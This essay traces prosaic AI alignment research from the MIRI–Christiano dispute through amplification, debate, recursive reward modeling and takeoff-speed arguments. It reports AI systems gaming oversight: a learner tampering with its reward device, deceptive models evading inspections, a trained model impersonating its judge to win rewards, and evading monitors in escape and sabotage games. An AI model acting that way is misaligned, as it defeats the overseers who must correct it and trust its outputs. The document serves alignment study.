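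MIRI argued on technical grounds that trial and error would not give enough confidence. MIRI (2015) cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One solution had none of the capacitors that human designers rely on. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested the design only on a simulated board that left out radio waves, they would not have seen how it could fail. MIRI concluded that testing a smarter-than-human system is essential, but that its designers also need to understand how its search works.

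The same essay raises a more basic problem, which is how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power. A brute-force learner can find actions that lead to a high score, but if it can reach the device that produces the score, its best plan is probably to tamper with the device. To pursue diamond itself, the system needs a model of the world in which it can identify carbon atoms, and it must keep track of them even after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. This is close to Christiano's complaint that reinforcement learning optimizes what is easy to calculate. MIRI concluded that AI needed a better theory first, whereas Christiano wanted to look for ways to direct the existing techniques.

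By October 2016, MIRI was calling itself "relatively pessimistic" about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms more principled than current machine learning. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, said that people could align only a small fraction of the enormous range of possible AI systems. He thought developers were unlikely to find one of these designs without a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reason.

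Christiano replied that it is very hard to establish that a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every method that anyone might think of. He compared it to proving that nobody can break into a computer system. No argument for infeasibility came near that standard. He added that trying to solve the problem would be worthwhile even if MIRI was right, since researchers would learn why it is so hard. If they found strong evidence that they could not solve it, the world would know that it could not build prosaic AGI first and catch up on alignment later, and that it would have to coordinate to avoid building it. He thought AI researchers would probably need such evidence before they seriously considered a different approach to AI.

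This is a good answer to anyone certain that the problem is insoluble, but a weaker one to Soares, who wrote that success was unlikely without better theory. A person can believe that without ruling out every possible method. Christiano's answer gives a reason to try, but little evidence about how likely success is.

MIRI had already announced in May 2016 that half of its team would spend at least a year on what to do if techniques like those of the day produced AGI (MIRI, 2016). *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a workshop that August, listed two assumptions behind the new agenda: future AI might be substantially similar to current machine learning, and AGI might come soon. MIRI staff regarded this as a relatively pessimistic scenario. Christiano and MIRI therefore agreed that the scenario deserved work, and disagreed mainly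 about how hopeful to be about it.

The labs also had practical reasons to prefer Christiano's program. In a strategy update, MIRI (2016) said its specialty included the parts of the problem least suited to academic and industry incentives. A company that trains neural networks can use a method for aligning them, but has less use for a theory that might require it to start over with different methods.

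### From an argument to a research program

Over the following years, "prosaic alignment" became the name of a style of research. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* defines it as an approach that assumes AGI will come from known techniques, and describes the work as often concrete and empirical because researchers can test proposals on existing systems. Christiano had argued that the possibility of AGI being built with known techniques deserved attention even if its probability was not far above 10%. The later definition treats this possibility as an assumption, which researchers can hold without having considered his argument.

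Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, wrote the most systematic survey of this program, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). He compared ways to build safe AI under what he called the current machine learning paradigm, leaving out plans to find a fundamentally different kind of AI or to coordinate globally against building advanced AI. He did not use the word "prosaic" or cite the 2016 post in the paper, although he used the term when he discussed the proposals online.

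Hubinger asked four questions about each proposal:

- Outer alignment: if the model really pursued the objective it was trained on, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues that objective, and not some other one?
- Training competitiveness: can a team with a reasonable lead afford the method without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: can the finished system do the work that people want from advanced AI?

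The two questions about competitiveness address Christiano's worry about developers who skimp on safety. His profit-maximizing organization is an example of outer alignment failure. Christiano wrote much less in the post about inner alignment, which became a central concern after Hubinger and others wrote a paper on it in 2019.

Seven of the proposals combine a check on the model with amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling, all ways of extending human supervision to harder tasks. The others are more varied. In "microscope AI", researchers train a model only to predict data, then inspect its internals and use what it has learned to make their own decisions. This avoids building an agent, but Hubinger doubted that prediction and planning can be separated so neatly. A model that can identify the best action in some situation probably does some planning to find it. In "STEM AI", developers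 train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it learns too little about people to deceive them well. Such a model might cure diseases, but it could not help with alignment research, because that requires thinking about people.

Almost all the proposals rely on tools for inspecting a network's internals, and Hubinger repeatedly raised the possibility that a deceptive model might defeat them. If developers inspect the model only occasionally, it may become deceptive between inspections and hide it. If they use inspection as a training signal, they may catch the problem earlier, but they risk producing a model whose internals only look safe to the inspector. Hubinger left most of his questions open and did not claim that any proposal would work. Four years after Christiano's post, researchers had much more specific plans and could test parts of them experimentally, but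 the dispute over feasibility was unresolved.

### The guess about methods in 2026

Ten years after the post, the guess that advanced AI would be built with known methods looks much more than 10% likely to be right. Leading systems, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, are large neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of data and then refine with reinforcement learning. Most large language models use the transformer, a design introduced in 2017, a year after the post. Christiano counted model architectures among the details that researchers would fill in. A stricter reader might not count the transformer as a detail, and the post gives no clear test for telling a detail from a new idea.

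Christiano was less accurate about which methods would lead to AGI. He expected prosaic superhuman AGI to come most likely from reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. Developers instead first got broad ability by training models to predict text, then built on it with reinforcement learning.

Some scientists still think known methods will fall short. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, a 2025 theory article, argues that devices would need new computing paradigms to replicate people. But AI could do most economically valuable work without replicating people.

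The success of deep learning does not show whether Christiano or MIRI was right about feasibility. MIRI was pessimistic about what would happen if AGI came from methods like these, so its objection became more relevant as the methods improved. Yudkowsky and others renewed it in 2021 and 2022.

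## Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, 2017 to 2018

Christiano had answered MIRI's doubts by saying that researchers should try to align AI built with known methods before declaring the task impossible. Limited human judgment was one obvious obstacle. People can use RLHF to train a simulated robot to do a backflip because they can recognize a backflip. But few people can tell whether a design for a city's transit system is good, and a learner that has to wait ten years to find out gets almost no feedback.

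Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for this problem in 2018, all of which use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. OpenAI published debate in May and iterated amplification in October, and DeepMind published recursive reward modeling in November. Christiano had already described amplification online, so Yudkowsky could criticize it in March, seven months before the paper. OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan later drew on the same ideas.

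### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a human expert *H* and a learner *X*, a neural network that answers questions. Together, *H* and several copies of *X* form a system called Amplify^H(X). Given a question, *H* thinks of a useful subquestion and a copy of *X* answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, *H* uses the answers to answer the original question. *X* is then trained to produce that final answer directly.

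The expert's time is expensive, so a second network, *H*′, learns to imitate the expert. Four processes run in parallel:

1. Amplify^H(X) answers a sample of questions, and the program records every subquestion and answer.
2. *H*′ learns from these records to predict which subquestions the expert asks and how the expert combines the answers.
3. Amplify^H′(X), with the imitator in the expert's place, answers many more questions.
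4. *X* learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

One of the paper's test tasks makes the cycle easy to follow. A permutation *σ* is a rule that sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two going to the same place. The question is where a number ends up after *k* steps. Suppose *σ* sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 to 3. The expert can look up single steps, and knows that taking 2*k* steps is the same as taking *k* steps twice:

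*σ*^(2*k*)(*x*) = *σ*^*k*(*σ*^*k*(*x*))

Suppose *X* has already learned to take two steps, and the question is where 1 ends up after four.

- Decomposition: *H* splits the four steps into two and two, and asks where 1 ends up after two steps.
- Sub-answers: *X* answers 2. *H* asks where 2 ends up after two steps, and *X* answers 3.
- Recombination: *H* gives 3 as the answer to the original question.
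- Retraining: the question and its answer join the training data, and *X* learns to answer four-step questions in one go.

*H* can then use the improved *X* to answer eight-step questions. In the experiment, four such extensions increased the number of steps the learner could handle from two or three to as many as 63.

The training goal is implicit in how *H* splits questions and combines answers, and nobody gives *X* the correct answers from outside. If the question were which of two transit designs is better, *H* would have to decide how much money reliability is worth, and *X* would learn such value judgments along with the facts.

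Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks. Besides repeated permutations, *X* had to evaluate a variable in a chain of 64 definitions, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find which tree in a forest of linked points contains a given point. A hard-coded algorithm replaced the human. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary supervised learning, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used the hard-coded algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it.

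"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" acknowledges that its experiments don't test whether people can decompose interesting real-world questions, or whether a network could learn those messy decompositions. The tasks also had known right answers so that success could be measured, whereas amplification is meant for tasks without known answers. For realistic tasks, the paper relies on a comparison with human organizations, which often outperform individuals. Copies of the model being trained have no office politics, and they don't have to cooperate efficiently. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

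### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate each other. Each system answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth, and training should lead both systems toward it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei regarded this claim as empirical and thought it might hold in some settings but not others.

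"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the single line of argument on which the two sides disagree, rather than compare every destination in the world.

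An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, suggests how far this could go. Replace the human judge with a program that can only do quick checks, meaning checks whose running time grows as a fixed power of the length of the question (polynomial time). With perfect players, the problems that the program can settle depend on the format:

| Format | Problems it can settle |
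|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | P, those it can solve quickly |
| One system proposes an answer and the judge checks it | NP, those with answers it can check quickly |
| Two systems debate for a polynomial number of turns | PSPACE, those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take |

For example, suppose the question is how many primes are below a billion. Alice gives a total and says how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to be able to add and to check whether that number is prime.

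The theorem assumes perfect play, which Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to come close to. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later pointed out that the original scheme also assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed new versions in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

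The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the corresponding rates were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of this gain depended on making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, the true digit won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

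The experiment was a very favorable case because the pixels shown were always accurate, so the debaters could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. People judging arguments in ordinary language may just keep believing what they already believed. Debate also follows a single line of argument, which does not suit questions that depend on adding up many pieces of weak evidence. "AI Safety via Debate" also raised the concern that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

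Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Amplification works through a tree of subquestions, while debate follows one path through such a tree.

### Recursive reward modeling

DeepMind's proposal extended RLHF more directly. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called the basic method reward modeling, after the reward model that learns to predict people's feedback, and suggested repeating it with a series of agents. The user first trains agent *A*₁ on a task that people can judge without help. Agent *A*ₖ₋₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of each later agent *A*ₖ.

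"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling: a research direction" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading each draft would take the user far too long. Other agents could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user would judge the novel with their help. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train these agents by ordinary reward modeling.

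The proposal rests on two stated assumptions:

- Agents can learn what users intend with sufficient accuracy.
- For many tasks that people want to solve, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

To support the assumption that a system can learn what users intend, Leike and colleagues pointed out that most people learn what others intend, and that neural networks had already learned fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. To support the assumption that checking an outcome is often easier than producing it, they cited the widespread belief among computer scientists that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. As an exception, they noted that judging a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question, unless the user also asks for an explanation.

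"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) did not test recursive reward modeling, and stated explicitly that it was not a plan guaranteed to produce aligned agents. The user has to divide the evaluation among helper agents without leaving anything out. If an agent is writing a novel and no helper checks whether it is original, for example, the agent is free to copy. The paper also left open whether errors accumulate, with small mistakes by one agent causing larger ones in the next. If errors stay bounded, one can argue by induction that the whole series is aligned, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps make the next one aligned.

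*Concrete Problems* had offered little reason to think that a remedy tested on weak agents would work on strong ones. Amplification and recursive reward modeling at least offer a mechanism, since the supervision is supposed to improve along with the system it supervises. Whether they work on strong systems therefore depends on every step of that process.

### Why the steps have to be small

According to Christiano and colleagues, Amplify^H(X) is only "modestly smarter" than *X* alone at each point in training, and *X* is trained to match this moving target. A large gap between the two causes problems, whichever is ahead.

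Suppose *X* can compute only two steps of the permutation, and *H* needs it to compute sixteen to answer a question about thirty-two. The sub-answers will be nonsense, so the combined answer that *X* trains on will be too. This wastes time, but it is easy to notice.

The more dangerous case is a learner that gets ahead of its overseer. If *X* improves so much in one round that it understands things *H* and the earlier copies together do not, they can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Training by reward will then favor whichever is easier to produce. The fault can also spread, because the new *X* helps supervise the next round. Pure imitation makes this less likely, since *X* only tries to match Amplify^H(X). But the paper expected many important applications to use the amplified system as a source of rewards, which *X* would then try to maximize.

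Leike and colleagues reproduced a small example from an Atari game. An agent that was not especially clever kept training against a reward model that had stopped learning. Its score according to the model kept rising, while its real score in the game collapsed.

Debate differs in that the judge can, in principle, be far weaker than the debaters. The debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Developers can arrange this by using the same network for both sides. Debate does rely on gradual change in one respect. Irving and colleagues hoped that early attempts by a system to manipulate the judge would be noticeable, for example because it suddenly won every game in which it spoke first. They admitted that this would not help if the first successful manipulation were enough to free the system.

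All of this concerns continuity inside a training process, which is separate from gradual progress in the world. A company could take a hundred small steps in a week, and outsiders would see only a sudden jump. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by a method much like amplification, with the rules of the game in place of the human. It improved step by step from random moves to superhuman play in a single training process. Gradual progress in the world does not guarantee small steps in training either, since a company can replace last year's model with a far larger one.

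All three papers needed a supply of intermediate systems, which developers can create deliberately. A commenter in the discussion of Yudkowsky's critique wrote that before developers have an extremely intelligent AI, they will have, "or could choose to train", a somewhat less intelligent one to oversee it. This gives some protection against a sudden takeoff, provided that developers are willing to spend the time and computing power. None of the papers argued that AGI would arrive gradually. They did not depend much on deep learning either, and Leike and colleagues said that most of their challenges and approaches would apply to other scalable learning methods.

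The two kinds of continuity combine when a lab uses its existing model to judge the next one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a natural way for AGI development to proceed. The step in training is then as large as the difference between two generations of models.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) credited Christiano with the valuable idea that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person, and so would avoid the usual dangers of training by reward. But Yudkowsky did not see how the whole scheme could work. Christiano added replies throughout the text.

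One objection was that a system made of good parts is not necessarily good. Christiano had described a large system of people who each work for a day on a small piece of a problem, without anyone seeing the whole. Yudkowsky argued that well-meaning workers could not steer a plan that none of them understood. He compared the system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside cannot make it order the food they like.

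Christiano replied that he thought misalignment came from specific optimization pressures. He aimed to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He was not assuming that good agents would necessarily combine into a good system. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned search together, and that amplification would then have failed.

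Yudkowsky also doubted that the system would be clever enough. His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus. He could not see how workers who start the day knowing arithmetic, and might learn algebra by the evening, would invent it. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far people can break up intellectual work, and wanted to settle the question by experiment. One commenter thought that many scientists with a week each could replace one scientist working for a year, but that scientists with ten minutes each could not, unless they became "human transistors" running a program that none of them understood. OpenAI's toy experiments that October could not settle the question, because the researchers already knew how to decompose every task.

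The objection most relevant to step size was Yudkowsky's argument about the first step, that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games an expert could not tell from that player's own. An AI that could imitate people faithfully would therefore already be extremely powerful, and no earlier aligned system would exist to oversee it. A less exact imitation might contain hidden faults. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also uses the computer's memory to send out cell phone signals. The solution is easy to check, but nobody would think to look for the signals.

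Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic and said he was not relying on it. He hoped that a slightly smarter overseer, with access to the learner's internal workings, could detect such side effects, and that other techniques could make disastrous failures very rare. He thought both problems were hard. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

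Language models have since learned to imitate human writing well while still far from superintelligent, which counts against the strongest version of this objection. But their imitation is inexact, and developers train them further with rewards, so the problem of hidden faults remains.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real, but thought MIRI's own research would run into most of them too. He also set himself a strict limit on how much a method could slow AI down, saying that one that made it even ten times slower was almost certain to fail.

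### What happens as the gap widens

Most of the experimental evidence since then is about debate. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), nobody had yet evaluated iterated amplification or recursive reward modeling on realistic tasks.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past an overseer, and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess. On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in general ability, using the best number of intermediate overseers:

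| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is weaker than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success fell further as the system being overseen became stronger. These are simple games between models that researchers had told to misbehave, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems.

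The same framework shows when small steps help. In a chain of overseers, every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₗ − *E*ₒ)/400))

over all the steps, where *E*ₗ is the rating of the overseen system in the game and *E*ₒ that of its overseer. Smaller steps improve the odds at each step, but there are more chances to fail.

To illustrate with invented ratings, suppose the total gap is 400 points and skill at the game rises in line with general ability. The overseer's advantage is its lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability.

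| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |

Dividing the gap into smaller steps helps, up to a point, if overseeing is easier than evading; otherwise, every extra step makes oversight worse. Engels and colleagues found the same general pattern, with a single step working best in games that favor the overseen side. The small steps in the 2018 proposals are therefore useful only if checking is easier than cheating, a condition similar to the second assumption of Leike and colleagues.

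The experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to real training. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. When a second copy of the model argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from about 73% to 75%, but accuracy did not collapse afterwards. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, and an extra round of debate partly made up for this. The result depended on a strict word limit for the critic, because without one the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers think debate training will lead to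 fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players.

The gap between critic and judge can also be too small for debate to be useful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The critic helped the judge in three pairs, where it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate made no difference.

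Results with human judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. It also describes earlier studies in which short debates did not make judges more accurate, but debate did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Rhetorical tricks such as jargon, extra length and faulty logic shifted verdicts toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had selected debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so the results may overstate how well such tricks usually work.

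## The argument that powerful AI would arrive gradually, 2018

"Takeoff speeds", an essay by Christiano, argued that AI in the wider world would advance gradually, a claim that none of the 2018 oversight proposals made. He published it on his own blog on February 24, 2018, while he was working at OpenAI. He thought people disagreed more about what would happen before anyone built a superintelligent AI than about what such an AI could do. He expected weaker AI to have transformed the world by then. Those who expected a fast takeoff imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

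### A test using world output

Christiano defined a slow takeoff by the growth of world output, the total value of what the world's economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. If output doubles in *T* years, its yearly growth rate is

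2^(1/*T*) − 1

Output doubles in eight years at about 9% annual growth, in four years at 19%, in two at 41% and in one at 100%. At the 3% a year that Christiano took as normal, doubling takes about 23 years. In a "slow" takeoff, the economy therefore first grows about six times as fast as usual, and later about five times faster still. AI also has large effects sooner in a slow takeoff, because the effects begin before the most powerful systems exist. Christiano guessed that AI capable of producing 50% yearly economic growth would come years before AI capable of producing 100%, rather than months or decades.

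*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can replace human labor perfectly, so that world output is the sum of what people and AI produce, and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3% a year, and sets human output at 100 in year 4. Its figures are rounded.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
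|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But AI goes from about a tenth of the economy in year 2 to producing as much as all of humanity in year 4. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy would grow by only about 26% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

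Christiano thought the usual arguments for a fast takeoff were all compatible with hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Such growth always passes his test, since the doublings take eight years, then four, two and one. But only two years separate the end of the four-year doubling from the start of the one-year doubling, so a government that waited for the four-year doubling to finish before acting would have very little time.

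The test's result can also depend on historical accidents. Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which world output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years. This case technically does not count, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before declining until 1300.

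### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's basic argument is that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will probably build it first. In his view, a somewhat worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would have nearly as much impact, including nearly as much economic growth and military power, so the world would change radically before the most powerful version appeared.

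Christiano supported this with an argument about investors. If a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train one that would only transform it. The earlier investor would collect enormous profits for six months. A rival could also spend less, gain a large military advantage sooner, and use it to stop the project. He expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily, leaving few such opportunities unused.

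Hardly anyone would dispute that a worse version usually comes first. The argument depends mainly on the claim about impact, which Yudkowsky rejected in a long commentary that MIRI published in 2021. The argument about investors also does not establish the timing. Six months of profits is much less than a four-year doubling of the world economy, which requires companies to use the weaker AI widely for years before anyone builds a much stronger one. Christiano expected the weaker AI to take longer to deploy than powerful AI would, but less time than the AI of 2018 did. Laws and cautious managers could delay deployment further without delaying research on stronger systems.

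World output may also be a poor measure of danger. An AI could do irreversible harm, for example by taking control of weapons, before economic growth accelerated.

The argument is only about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually. It would apply equally to AI built by some new method, and it does not show that a safety technique tested on a slightly worse version of an AI system would still work on the better one.

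### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. If the next-best thing to AGI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and little would happen before AGI arrived.

He answered that evolution selects for reproduction, not usefulness, and that a trait that isn't selected for can change abruptly while the selected one changes smoothly. Intelligence helps groups of humans a great deal, but an individual gains little from passing knowledge on to the next generation, and evolution doesn't select traits for their later benefits. AI developers, by contrast, will select for usefulness at every stage. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace co-founded, wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that this implies it should be possible to build agents with chimpanzee-sized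 brains that are humanlike but somewhat less capable.

This answer assumes that developers can select directly for the abilities that matter. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early reply, questions this because AI researchers have mostly worked with narrow substitutes for intelligence, such as skill at a game. It also suggests that the human case reveals "cliffs" among possible designs, where a small change brings a large gain. A commenter replied that evolution may have started selecting for intelligence very late and then made fast but continuous progress. In that case, the human example is weak evidence either way.

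Richard Ngo examined the dispute more closely in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He focused on culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, and split Christiano's answer into two claims:

- Human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along.
- People will continually optimize for whatever makes their AIs more capable.

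Ngo put the probability of the claim about evolution at about 50% and that of the claim about AI developers at about 30%. Christiano's answer depends on both claims being true, which would have a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% if they were independent.

The argument from evolution is open to doubt because culture may become useful quite suddenly. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of copying lasts 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 to 20, so a modest gain in memory or social skill could make culture much more valuable. Even a process that selected for culture throughout might then show an abrupt rise. As for AI developers, Ngo pointed out that the field had dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. He also thought developers might fail to specify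 the abilities they wanted, and instead train on whatever was easy to measure and hope that the skills generalized, as happened with GPT-3.

A commenter objected that the target of selection matters, not how cleverly anyone pursues it. For example, a student making steady progress in physics may improve very quickly at abstract algebra after taking it up, simply because the student was not trying to learn it before. Ngo found Christiano's answer plausible but far from fully convincing. He moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, partly because he was unsure he had framed the question correctly.

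The later *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a different reason not to generalize from human evolution to AI. Culture let humans accumulate knowledge across generations, which gave them access to a resource perhaps a billion times larger than the one evolution had been using. AI developers already increase the computing power used for each new model by a large factor, so no untapped resource of comparable size remains. This supports Christiano's conclusion without relying on his claim about what evolution selected for.

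### Missing insights, thresholds and feedback

AGI might depend on one key insight, so that little works before someone finds it and everything works afterwards. Christiano replied that few technologies had developed this way, and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. This argument rests on track record and would fail if general intelligence turned out to be an unusually simple invention. AI Impacts notes that researchers may already have the crucial algorithm in deep learning. The remaining work would then mostly be accumulating enough hardware, which people would traditionally expect to produce continuous progress. The same-methods part of the premise therefore somewhat supports gradual arrival but does not guarantee it.

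A related idea is that AI must cross a threshold of universality, beyond which it can keep learning on its own until it reaches any level of ability. Christiano expected developers who wanted universality to accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, so the first universal AI would be weak. He thought researchers could already build an extremely slow one, but he did not give his argument for this or rely on it. His reply assumes that developers can reach universality sooner by spending more or accepting slower systems, which would not work if they were missing a necessary insight.

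Christiano wrote that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. This is plausible, but a slow takeoff also requires a long enough interval between the two, which Yudkowsky's chain-reaction example gives reason to doubt. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate events, so expecting this of AI requires a specific reason. The project would change its view if quantitative models of the self-improvement loop gave very fast growth. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* later described a quantitative model of the loop, but the model assumes that ability rises continuously with computing power and better algorithms.

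Finally, training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the first group to train an AGI could immediately run a huge number of copies. Christiano answered that someone else would already have trained a slightly worse model. AI Impacts makes the same point with audio players. A new player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one almost as good. Copying can therefore amplify a jump in ability but should not create one. This reply works only if successive models are close in ability, and a company that suddenly trained a far larger model might produce one much more capable than the last.

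### Jumps in other technologies

Christiano thought his basic argument had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. There was little systematic evidence when he wrote. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), substantially updated in April 2020, provided a fuller test. It measured each jump as the number of years of progress it represented at the previous rate, minus the years that had actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600, had been rising by two a year, and reached 800 five years later, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

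They called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

| Development | Measure | Jump in years of previous progress |
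|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | None above 10 |
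| AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, 2012 | Share of images labeled wrongly | None above 10 |

Nearly a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but the researchers had looked for technologies likely to show one, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" discontinuities in 12 of a separate sample of 50 technologies. If a third of those were large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author thought might still be too high.

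The results also depend on how the researchers extend the earlier trend and which measure they use. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if they assumed exponential growth, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they assumed hyperbolic growth. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight, but not clearly in energy per dollar.

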